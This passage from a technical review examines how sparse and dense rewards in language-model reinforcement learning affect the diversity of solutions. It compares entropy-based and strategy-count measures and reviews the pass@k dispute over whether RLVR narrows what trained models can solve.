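The source of the step scores could explain the difference. PRIME learns them from outcomes, while DataPRM also uses information from larger models and from running code. A reward that adds new information might make a model more accurate without narrowing its policy as much. This could also explain why Singh and colleagues found no benefit from step scores the model generated for itself.

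However, outside knowledge did not reliably help in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher than with the outcome reward when a separate mathematics model supplied the continuations (95% interval −0.7 to +5.2), and 0.9 points lower than with the outcome reward when a reward model trained on step labels supplied the credits (95% interval −4.9 to +2.4). Each comparison used eight seeds.

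In another pilot, they rewarded the model directly with that reward model's step scores. The model stopped putting its final answers in the required format, and accuracy ended at 4%, compared with 41% for outcome-only GRPO. Adding the outcome reward did not prevent the failure. Qiu and colleagues replace the last step's score with the outcome whenever the two disagree, a safeguard that may matter here. The term "process reward" covers signals with very different effects.

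### Raising the hit rate with the same reward

The comparison with the most seeds is the experiment described earlier, in which Singh and colleagues raised the hit rate by choosing problems with a predicted success rate near one half. They also measured pass@8.

| Model | Seeds | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 54 | +1.7 points | +0.9 points |
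| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60 | +0.8 points | +0.5 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | −0.4 points | −1.1 points |

On the smallest model, the share of test problems left unsolved after eight tries fell from 27.1% to 26.2%. The second model's gain in pass@8 is too small to distinguish from zero. Llama's loss in pass@8 is barely distinguishable from zero, and the method had made its training problems harder on average because the model could already solve most of the candidates. The hit rate rose by at least about 8 percentage points on all three models, so a higher hit rate alone does not determine how coverage changes.

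The gain may also be temporary. When Singh and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long with a stricter answer checker, pass@8 was 1.3 points higher at the halfway point but 0.2 points lower at the end. The method seems to have sped up learning more than it changed the range of problems the model could eventually solve.

### More original proposals, but fewer kinds

Variety is easier to study with rewards for creative work, because such work has no single correct answer. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write research proposals. The agent receives the title of a funded research project and takes up to five actions before submitting its proposal. It can search for papers, simulate a debate, or use an action called "spark", which identifies an assumption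 and reverses it.

In the outcome-only condition, another language model graded the final proposal for novelty, feasibility and relevance. The second condition added grades for each intermediate action, based on whether it explored something new and whether it contributed to the final proposal. Kargupta and colleagues averaged the action scores and combined them with the outcome score into a single reward. Both conditions gave the reward at the end and neither made it pass-or-fail, so they differed mainly in what the reward measured.

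To measure quality, they compared each proposal with a reference proposal that a language model had reconstructed from information about the funded project. One judge model chose the more original of the two, and another predicted which would lead to more citations. To measure diversity, they used a classifier to sort the proposals from all the test topics into seven research approaches, such as relaxing an assumption or building a tool, and seven types of contribution, such as a dataset or a theory. The table gives the effective number of categories of each kind that the proposals covered.

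| Measure | Outcome only | Process and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Judged more original than the reference | 56.3% | 61.6% |
| Predicted to receive more citations than the reference | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| Effective number of research approaches | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Effective number of contribution types | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The process reward made individual proposals more original on average, but the proposals as a group covered fewer kinds of research. The 95% confidence intervals of the two conditions overlap for originality but not for either measure of coverage. These intervals account only for which proposals were in the test sample, not for differences between training runs, so chance events in training could still explain some of the gap.

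The process reward's measure of exploration may explain why originality and coverage moved in opposite directions. The reward compares an action only with earlier actions in the same attempt, so a model could find one varied sequence of actions and repeat it for every topic. The reward also subtracts points for unused actions, which could make attempts more alike in length. The trained agent chose "spark" more often than its base model did, but Kargupta and colleagues don't report how often the outcome-only agent chose it, so their data can't confirm this explanation.

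They also randomly replaced some of the agent's chosen actions, mostly early in training, to expose it to unfamiliar ones. They report that removing these replacements reduced coverage by about 0.7 research approaches. However, that figure compares the run without replacements, which their results list as a process-reward run, with the outcome-only run. Between the two process-reward runs, removing the replacements reduced coverage by less than 0.1 approaches, so most of the difference seems to come from the reward.

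Whether adding the process reward helped or hurt originality also depended on whether the agent had instructions on how creatively to perform its actions. Kargupta and colleagues trained another agent with the same actions but without these instructions. With the outcome reward alone, judges preferred its proposals for originality 46.6% of the time. Adding the process reward reduced this to 6.5%, the same as before training.

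In this experiment, outcome-only training did not reduce variety below that of an untrained model. The trained agent's proposals covered an effective 6.6 research approaches, compared with 5.2 for an untrained Qwen3 model of the same size asked to write proposals directly. The trained agent could also search, debate and reverse assumptions, so training alone may not explain the increase. The result shows that a model can still have broad coverage across topics after reinforcement learning, but not whether it would write different proposals if asked about the same topic many times.

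### Similarity between training runs

*Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation* (2026) compares two rewards for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, with three seeds for each. One reward was pass or fail. The other added a continuous score for how similar the model's answer was to a reference.

The standard deviation of success rates across seeds was 0.129 with the binary reward and 0.019 with the combined reward. The study attributes the larger spread to the binary reward's lack of a gradient on roughly 82–88% of training steps.

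One failed run accounts for most of this difference. The study reports a success rate of 0.360 for one binary-reward seed and says that another seed's output degenerated severely. Combined with the reported standard deviation and confidence interval, these details imply success rates of about 0.36, 0.34 and 0.08 for the three binary-reward runs. The two successful runs were therefore about as close to each other as the runs with the combined reward were. The denser reward may have prevented a failure, but the data don't show that it made successful runs more alike.

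Success rates are also weak evidence about strategies. Two models that each solve 34% of tasks may solve different ones, or use different methods on the same ones. The combined reward could well make strategies more alike, because it rewards every run for getting closer to the same reference answers. That effect would come from what the reward measures, so a continuous score that accepted many kinds of answer might not have it.

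Singh and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the spread of results on a seven-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation of accuracy gains was 4.8 points with the outcome reward, 7.1 points with a step reward of weight 1, and 22.0 points with a step reward of weight 5. At weight 5, three of five runs lost at least 15 points from their peak accuracy, compared with none of the five outcome-only runs. Results can vary because some runs never learn from a sparse reward or because some break down under an overly strong dense one. In both studies, the spread mainly reflects how reliably training succeeds, not a range of good solutions.

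### Combining the comparisons

| Study | What became denser | Model size and runs | Measure of diversity | Result with the denser reward | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Resolution | 7 billion; no spread across runs reported | Entropy, pass@3 | Both higher | Knowledge from larger models |
| Singh and colleagues, step rewards | Timing | 1.5 billion; 2 seeds per weight | Entropy | Higher at high weight | Accuracy halved; both weights were dense |
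| Singh and colleagues, problem selection | Hit rate | 0.6 to 3 billion; 24 to 60 seeds | Pass@8 | Higher on one model, unclear or lower on others | Problem difficulty changed |
| *The Entropy Mechanism*, PRIME | Timing | 7 billion for the shared curve; no spread across runs reported | Entropy | Near zero, as with outcome rewards | Speed of entropy loss not compared |
| Kargupta and colleagues | Added scores for actions | 8 billion; no spread across runs reported | Kinds of proposal across topics | Fewer kinds | Reward measured different qualities |
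| *Sparse Binary Reward* | Resolution | 7 billion; 3 seeds | Spread of success rates | Smaller | One failed run; reference answers added |

The comparisons don't support a general rule that dense rewards preserve diversity or that they reduce it. Entropy was higher with a denser reward in one model that improved and in one that failed, but it still fell to near zero with PRIME. The strongest evidence of reduced variety comes from proposals across topics, where the new reward measured different qualities rather than just grading the old ones more finely.

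None of these experiments counts how many methods a model uses to solve the same problem, so they can't test the earlier prediction that a finely graded reward keeps selecting among correct methods after a pass-or-fail reward has mostly stopped doing so.

DataPRM would be convenient for a controlled comparison of sparse and dense rewards, because the same step scores could be used to build several rewards. One agent would receive each score when it completes the step, and a second would receive the sum of the scores at the end. Comparing these two would test the effect of timing. A third agent would receive only a pass or a fail, depending on whether the sum exceeded a threshold, and comparing it with the second would test the effect of resolution. Because all three rewards would come from the same scores, differences between the agents at equal accuracy would be much easier to attribute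 to reward density.

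## Is entropy the right measure of diversity?

Several of the comparisons above measured diversity by policy entropy. For example, Qiu and colleagues' data-analysis agent had higher entropy with step scores than without them. But entropy measures how unpredictable a model's output is, and a model can be unpredictable in its methods, its wording or its mistakes.

### Strategies, wordings and mistakes

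Suppose a model always gets the odd-number sum right and has 16 equally likely ways of writing the solution. The entropy of its complete answers is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, whether all 16 use the same algebraic method in different words or they use four methods with four wordings each.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate these cases. If Y is a complete correct answer and Z is the strategy it uses, then

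H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y | Z)

where H(Z) is the entropy over strategies and H(Y | Z) is the average entropy of the wording within a strategy. The split is exact as long as each answer belongs to one strategy. Raising 2 to the power H(Z) gives the effective number of strategies.

| Correct solutions | H(Z) | H(Y \| Z) | H(Y) | Effective number of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy, 16 wordings | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
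| Four strategies, four wordings each | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Sixteen strategies, one wording each | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Entropy can even rise while strategies disappear. If the model with four strategies drops three of them but learns 64 equally likely wordings for the one it keeps, H(Y) goes up from 4 to 6 bits.

Mistakes add entropy too. If the model is right with probability p, the entropy of all its answers is

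H(all answers) = H(right or wrong) + p H(correct answers) + (1 − p) H(wrong answers)

Suppose the model is right half the time, with four equally likely correct solutions and 64 equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 6, or 5 bits. If training removes every mistake and keeps all four solutions, entropy falls to 2 bits. If training also removes three of the four solutions, entropy falls to zero.

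Yu and colleagues also separate sound reasoning from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, because a verifier that checks only the final answer accepts both. Without this separation, faulty reasoning that reaches 400 by luck would count as an extra strategy.

### What averaging over tokens hides

The token average that researchers usually report gives a choice of method no more weight than a choice between "so" and "thus".

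Suppose a solution has 200 tokens. One token determines which of four equally likely methods the model uses, and contributes 2 bits of entropy. Each of the other 199 contributes 0.1 bits.

| Change during training | Average token entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.110 bits |
| The model drops three of its four methods | 0.100 bits (−9%) |
| The model keeps all four methods, but its wording entropy halves | 0.060 bits (−45%) |

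Average per-token entropy barely changes when most of the methods are lost, but it nearly halves when the wording becomes more uniform. The same choice of method would also contribute half as much to the average in a 400-token solution.

Measurements on real models fit this picture. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that entropy fell most in tokens unrelated to the task objective in a seven-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified "planning tokens", which belong to phrases that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The rest mostly reflected variation in phrasing or calculation.

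High-entropy tokens also cluster together, so methods that branch a solution at these tokens can place the branching points too close to each other. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) raised a pass rate from 12.0 to 15.3 by forcing the points apart. Choosing branching points by the entropy of whole sentences worked better still, so clustering was only part of the problem.

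Token entropy also depends on how often the model fails. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of model with six methods each, and in all 12 cases wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones. The difference was statistically clear in 10 cases when they compared answers to the same questions. A model that makes fewer mistakes can therefore have lower average entropy even if its correct solutions are as varied as before.

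Token entropy tracks diversity of wording well. Jin and colleagues trained a model with four settings of an entropy bonus, including a negative one that pushed entropy down. The rank correlation between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences, up to five words long, in the model's answers averaged 0.88. The entropy gap that Qiu and colleagues found is therefore decent evidence about diversity of wording, but it may be unrelated to diversity in methods of data analysis.

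### A law connecting entropy and accuracy

The best evidence that entropy is a useful measure concerns accuracy, not diversity. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* fitted the curve introduced earlier for accuracy R and token entropy H,

R = −a exp(H) + b

to training runs of 11 models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding. For illustration, take a = 0.3 and b = 0.9. Accuracy is then about 41% at an entropy of 0.5, 57% at 0.1, and 60% at zero, where it can rise no further.

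The curve fit more than 200 measurements with only two constants. For the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers fitted it to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The predictions were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding, and by 0.5 and 1.9 points at the final step. Both constants changed smoothly with model size, so they can be estimated for a large model from smaller ones in the same family.

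The law applies to training without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, and it forecasts well there. But the fit doesn't establish the paper's interpretation, that the policy gives up entropy to gain accuracy and stops improving when no entropy is left. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at the start of training and then level off, and two such quantities can follow a smooth curve even if neither causes the other.

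Jin and colleagues tested whether a model must give up entropy to become more accurate. They switched on an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its value before training. Entropy then hovered around that value, yet accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, kept rising and passed that of a model trained without the bonus.

They also found that the correlation between entropy and accuracy depends on the test. For a model trained only on mathematics, the correlation was −0.89 on coding problems, +0.63 on following instructions, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks.

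Accuracy doesn't consistently rise or fall with entropy across training methods either. One of Yu and colleagues' six methods drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training, yet its two models solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, another set of competition problems. Another method finished with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy on the smaller model. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but a reliable link between entropy and accuracy across methods should have been visible.

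Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, held entropy near four different targets and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, with entropy collapse | 51.6% |
| Entropy target 0.25 | 53.0% |
| Entropy target 0.50 | 54.8% |
| Entropy target 0.75 | 53.5% |
| Entropy target 1.00 | 53.1% |

An intermediate entropy target worked best, though the differences between targets were small. The method controls entropy by adding a few correct answers sampled at a higher or lower temperature (a setting for how random the sampling is). The runs therefore differed in their training data as well as their entropy.

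### Does changing entropy change performance?

Several studies found that reducing entropy improved performance, which suggests that high entropy is not valuable in itself. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models only for low entropy, with no correct answers to learn from, and their scores improved on five benchmarks. The largest gains came from specialized mathematics models that had often failed to follow instructions, so better reasoning explains only part of those gains.

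*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) trained a model to minimize entropy on a single unlabeled problem. According to *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025), ten steps of this training brought larger gains than reinforcement learning with thousands of problems and carefully designed rewards. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* also describes a method that lowers entropy while the model is answering, without changing its weights. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat GPT-4o on a scientific coding benchmark.

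Lower entropy helps if the model's most common answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers the entropy and raises the probability of the correct answer to 57%. If the model instead gives one of the wrong answers 40% of the time and the correct answer 20% of the time, the same operation reduces the probability of the correct answer to 14%.

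Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tried to separate entropy from learning which answers are right. They trained models with GRPO but decided each reward by a coin flip, so the reward contained no information about correctness. They also switched *clipping* on and off. Clipping limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Here, an update could raise the probability to at most 1.2 times its old value.

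With clipping, the entropy of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model fell steadily. Without clipping, its entropy rose and its accuracy on MATH500 often improved. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved with clipping. Without it, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when the updates became unstable. When the mathematics model was trained on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving. In one such setting, the policy had low entropy and performed poorly.

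Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no deterministic causal relationship between entropy and performance. Their results show that neither more nor less entropy is always better. Entropy may still affect performance, but these results can't isolate its effect because clipping also changes the size and stability of updates. The squaring example suggests that no fixed rule holds because the effect of removing entropy depends on whether the probability moves toward correct answers or wrong ones.

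### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* groups outputs by meaning and measures the entropy over the groups. Researchers who use the term group outputs in quite different ways, and the choice of grouping determines what the measure can detect.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) compute semantic entropy by grouping solutions by their final answer. Suppose four of eight attempts at the odd-number sum give 400, two with algebra and two with diagrams, and the other four give four different wrong numbers. If every attempt has equal weight, semantic entropy is 2 bits. After training, all eight give 400, still half with algebra and half with diagrams, and semantic entropy is zero. The measure shows how unsure the model is of the answer, and the paper uses it to sort problems by difficulty, but it cannot detect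 a second correct method. Cao and colleagues also weight each attempt by its probability instead of equally, so one short, likely solution can outweigh many long ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) computes entropy from how often each answer appears and calls it answer-level entropy, which is a clearer name.

Wang, Xu and colleagues instead extract sequences of three to five words from successful solutions, cluster those with similar meanings, and keep the 20% of clusters that appear in the most solutions. They define semantic entropy as the entropy of the frequency distribution of these "strategic" phrases in the model's output.

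Measured by semantic entropy, diversity often grew during training. Semantic entropy rose steadily in Qwen models and fell then rose in a Llama model, while accuracy improved in both. In a model that handles images and text, token entropy collapsed but semantic entropy stayed high. A version trained with extra weight on planning tokens had higher semantic entropy than one trained with ordinary GRPO and ended up more accurate.

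Adding a token-entropy bonus to GRPO on a seven-billion-parameter model raised token entropy and made answers longer, but it lowered average accuracy over six benchmarks by about 4 points. Most of the loss came from MATH500, where accuracy was 57.4% with the bonus and 77.6% without it.

These results are good evidence that token entropy can fall while a model's reasoning becomes more elaborate, but weaker evidence that the model keeps several methods for each problem. Counting strategic phrases across many problems cannot separate variety within one solution from variety between solutions to the same problem. A model could write nearly the same solution every time, and the count would still show varied phrases if that solution contained "let's try a different approach", "but wait" and "consider the case where". The solutions also grew longer during training, which leaves more room for such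 phrases.

### Template collapse and mutual information

Entropy can also stay high when a model's reasoning no longer depends on the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this *template collapse* in *RAGEN-v2*. They observed it in language-model agents they trained on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, web shopping and mathematics.

If X is the input and Z is now the text of the model's reasoning, then

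H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies for a single input. I(X; Z), the *mutual information*, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. Suppose a model faces 16 equally common problems.

| Reasoning | H(Z \| X) | I(X; Z) | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 generic plans, chosen at random for every problem | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| One plan specific to each problem | 0 | 4 | 4 |
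| Four plans specific to each problem | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The model with generic plans has the highest entropy for any one problem, but its plans have nothing to do with the problems.

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it. They take a piece of reasoning and compute how likely the model would be to write it in response to each input in a batch. If the true input usually gives the highest likelihood, the reasoning depends on the input. With 64 inputs, the true one would rank first only 1.6% of the time if the reasoning didn't depend on it.

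Without countermeasures, this matching accuracy fell early in training, before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and data filters, the best estimate of mutual information had a moderate rank correlation with task success (+0.39), compared with correlations between −0.11 and −0.14 for entropy.

The proposed cause involves the hit rate. Prompts were sorted into six groups by how much rewards varied between attempts at the same prompt. The reward's contribution to the update grew with this variation, while the contribution from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus was about the same in every group. When nearly all attempts earn the same reward, the penalty and bonus therefore dominate the update, and neither depends on solving the problem. Training only on prompts with more varied rewards raised average peak success on four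 tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% in the main configuration. By this account, a low hit rate can preserve entropy while making the reasoning less useful, but only if training includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus.

Mutual information between inputs and outputs is also an imperfect measure of diversity. A model that restates the question before answering would score high whatever it did next, because its output would be easy to match to its input. A model with one fixed plan per problem also scores high, so the measure cannot show whether a model retains several methods for the same problem.

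### Measuring correct solutions only

Another approach is to ignore wrong answers. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, point out that there are far more ways to be wrong than right, so pushing up ordinary entropy can mostly produce more varied errors. Their *effective entropy* sums only over correct answers:

H_eff = −Σ r(y) π(y) log π(y)

where r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the variety of errors but combines accuracy with diversity. A model that is right half the time, with four equally likely correct solutions, scores 1.5 bits. A model that is always right but has only three solutions scores 1.58. Fu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and count strategies separately.

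Pass@k, which also mixes accuracy with variety, becomes uninformative when k is very small or very large. At small k, it can level off early. In Wang, Xu and colleagues' image-and-text model, pass@8 on the training problems soon became the same for two training methods that later differed in accuracy. At large k, luck becomes important. Wang, Li and colleagues report a pass@1024 on AIME 2025 of 73.3% for a seven-billion-parameter model before training and 63.3% after GRPO. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give an expected pass@1024 of 64%. The trained model doesn't guess at random, but a score at such a large k doesn't show whether a correct answer came from a rarely used method or a lucky guess.

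The **Vendi score**, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced, measures diversity without a list of strategies. The calculation starts with a table of how similar each pair of outputs is, from 0 to 1, and divides every entry by the number of outputs. The score is the exponential of the entropy of that table's eigenvalues, which is an effective number of distinct outputs. For two algebraic solutions and two diagrams, with similarity 1 within each method and 0 between methods, the score is 2.

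The score depends heavily on the similarity measure. If the measure gives any two solutions to the same problem a similarity of at least 0.9 because they share a topic, the two methods above score at most about 1.2. A measure based on wording might give four algebraic solutions pairwise similarities of 0.5, and they would then score 2.9 despite using the same method.

Counting the distinct solution methods is the most direct way to measure whether strategies survive. A person or a language model reads the correct solutions to one problem and groups those that use the same core idea. Yu and colleagues used a fixed model for this and checked its groupings against human judgments. The count depends on how finely the judge divides methods, and labeling errors create false variety. If every solution uses algebra but the judge labels 10% of them as diagrams, the effective number of strategies appears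 to be 1.38 instead of 1.

The number of different methods counted also depends on how many correct solutions are examined. Suppose a model's correct solutions use one method 80% of the time and two others 10% each. Four correct solutions contain 1.7 different methods on average, and sixteen contain 2.6. A more accurate model produces more correct solutions, so it can seem to have more methods even if its mix is the same. Fu and colleagues avoided this by comparing equal numbers of correct solutions on problems that all the compared models had solved. With this control, training for effective entropy still increased the number of distinct strategies.

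### Genotype and phenotype

Biologists distinguish an organism's *genotype*, its heritable makeup, from its *phenotype*, its observable form and behavior. Different genotypes can produce the same phenotype. For example, the Avida programs that performed EQU in different ways were genotypically diverse. Novelty search, by contrast, rewarded phenotypic diversity.

Token entropy counts two wordings of one method as different, while a count of methods treats them as the same. This difference only loosely resembles the one between genotypic and phenotypic diversity, because the heritable part of a model is its weights. Wording and method are both part of the phenotype, described at different levels of detail.

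Varied wording may occasionally lead a model to a new method. But unlike the neutral changes that helped the Royal Road hill climber, a change in wording doesn't carry over to the next attempt unless an update reinforces it.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the model still produce varied text? | Token entropy, or the share of distinct word sequences |
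| How accurate will this training run become? | The fitted entropy–accuracy curve, if nothing controls entropy |
| How unsure is the model of the answer? | Entropy over final answers |
| Does the reasoning depend on the problem? | Mutual information between input and reasoning |
| How many problems can the model solve within k tries? | Pass@k, with k small enough that guessing adds little |
| How varied are outputs that have no obvious categories? | The Vendi score, with a similarity measure checked on known examples |
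| How many methods does the model use for one problem? | Effective number of strategies, from equal numbers of correct solutions |

The identity behind template collapse can also measure diversity between training runs, with X as the run and Z as the strategy. If one run always uses algebra and another always uses diagrams, the strategies pooled equally from both have an entropy of 1 bit, while the entropy within each run is zero. The diversity between runs is the difference, 1 bit.

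## Do trained models use fewer strategies?

Averages over tokens cannot show whether a model has lost a method, so several groups have tested finished or partly trained models directly. Most of this work concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and the reward usually depends only on whether the answer is right. The largest body of evidence comes from counting the problems a model can still solve. A few studies examine the choices it makes while solving them.

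### The pass@k dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions trained mostly by GRPO, using the same prompts and sampling settings. They raised k, the number of tries per problem, into the hundreds.

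With one try per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of tries grew, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did.

On any single problem, a higher success rate raises pass@k at every k. The two curves can therefore cross only if training lowered the success rate on some problems, as in this two-problem example.

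| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Programming tests, which are hard to pass by luck, showed the same crossing.

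Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. They concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results, but *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, could extend the range of problems a model can solve.

The mathematics models in the main comparison were rewarded only for correctness. None were trained with a denser reward, so the results show that coverage fell after sparse-reward training but not that sparsity caused the drop. They also don't show whether the trained models had fewer methods for the problems they still solved.

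### New solutions and lost ones

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses more problems than it gains. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for such gains in a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems), with eight attempts per problem. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others.

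Chance accounts for some of this movement. A problem that a model solves on average once in 400 attempts will go unsolved in 53% of tests with 256 attempts, so it can seem to enter or leave the solvable set even when the model's success rate hasn't changed.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to *overtraining*. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on the problem cannot improve this score, but it keeps concentrating the policy. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

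The argument is weaker for a problem where the one success was lucky. At a true success rate of 0.1%, pass@256 is only 23%, so more training could still help. But a model rarely solves such a problem even once in eight tries.

In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts. This raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's score. Training on problems the model solved more often lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so eight failures produce no update. Their reward gives wrong answers −1, which can make those answers less likely if the trainer doesn't subtract the average.

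This experiment comes closer to testing density than the others in the dispute, because the reward rule stayed fixed while the success rate of the training problems varied. It suggests that frequent success can speed up the loss of coverage. But problems with more successes are also easier, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of frequent success from that of easier problems.

Other replies also favor changing what models practice. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that RLVR leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged and mostly improves performance on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend the range of problems the model can solve, but the model then forgets easy ones. Pass@k can rise where the model forgets little, as on tasks unlike the training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*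 (2026) proposes a training schedule aimed at problems near the limit of the model's ability.

According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve more problems and keeps the trained model ahead. Later epochs had the opposite effect in Yuan and colleagues' work, so longer training alone cannot be enough.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to "contain" a solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR without outside help can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains. But if training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten, it has reweighted something the base model "contained" and also made a practically unsolvable problem solvable.

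By late 2026, the two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Standard RLVR often reduces average coverage at large k, and it can do so even when the model learns to solve some new problems. It is still unclear how much the gains can grow with better training. The main evidence on both sides comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish a limit for larger models or longer runs.

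### Branching from a shared prefix

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR narrows a model's choice of reasoning or only its choice of wording. They collected about 20,000 solutions with correct final answers to 235 AIME problems from a range of leading models. A language model split each solution into steps and merged steps that meant the same thing. This produced a tree for each problem, in which solutions share a path until their reasoning diverges.

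The study compares RLVR-trained models with distilled ones. In its two main cases, RLVR started from the distilled model, so the comparison shows what RLVR changed. In two other cases, RLVR and distillation started separately from the same base model, so a difference could come from either method.

In the first test, a model reads the solution up to a branching point and assigns probabilities to two possible next steps. Saha and colleagues average each step's log-probability over its tokens, convert the two averages into shares that add up to 1, and take the entropy of those shares. Lower entropy means a stronger preference. Averaging makes the preference look weaker than it is. If one 50-token step has an average log-probability 0.2 higher than another of the same length, the shares are 55% and 45%, but the model is about 22,000 times as likely to write the first step.

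When the two steps differed in meaning, all four RLVR-trained models had stronger preferences than their distilled counterparts. In three of the four, the change was larger than for steps that differed only in style, although the evidence for Qwen3-8B was weak (p = 0.11). Every candidate step came from a solution with a correct final answer, so a drop in obvious errors cannot explain the result.

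In the second test, Saha and colleagues sampled 128 continuations from each model for each of 200 shared prefixes, then grouped the continuations by meaning.

| Average change after RLVR | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations in the largest group | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |
| Entropy over groups | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Number of groups observed | −2.3 | −8.0 |

If these entropies use natural logarithms, the effective number of groups fell by about 16% and 35%, a clear narrowing but far from a collapse to one continuation. The test includes faulty continuations as well as sound ones, so some of the missing groups may have been mistakes. The groups also depend on a language-model judge, which made 5 errors in 100 decisions the researchers checked.

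### Masking moves in a maze

Mistakes are easier to tell apart from alternative strategies in a maze, because a program can identify every illegal move. Saha and colleagues first trained models on 30,000 solutions from a maze-solving program, then trained them with RLVR on 12,000 mazes. RLVR made the routes less varied. The entropy of the squares that Qwen3-8B visited fell from 2.34 to 1.81.

Some of this drop could be harmless, since a model that stops walking into walls also becomes more predictable. To find out, the researchers *masked* illegal moves, setting their probability to zero and rescaling the rest. At a junction with a wall and two open routes, masking leaves only the two routes, with probabilities that sum to one.

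| Policy | Wall | Route 1 | Route 2 | Routes 1 and 2 after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% and 50% |
| RLVR only removes mistakes | 10% | 45% | 45% | 50% and 50% |
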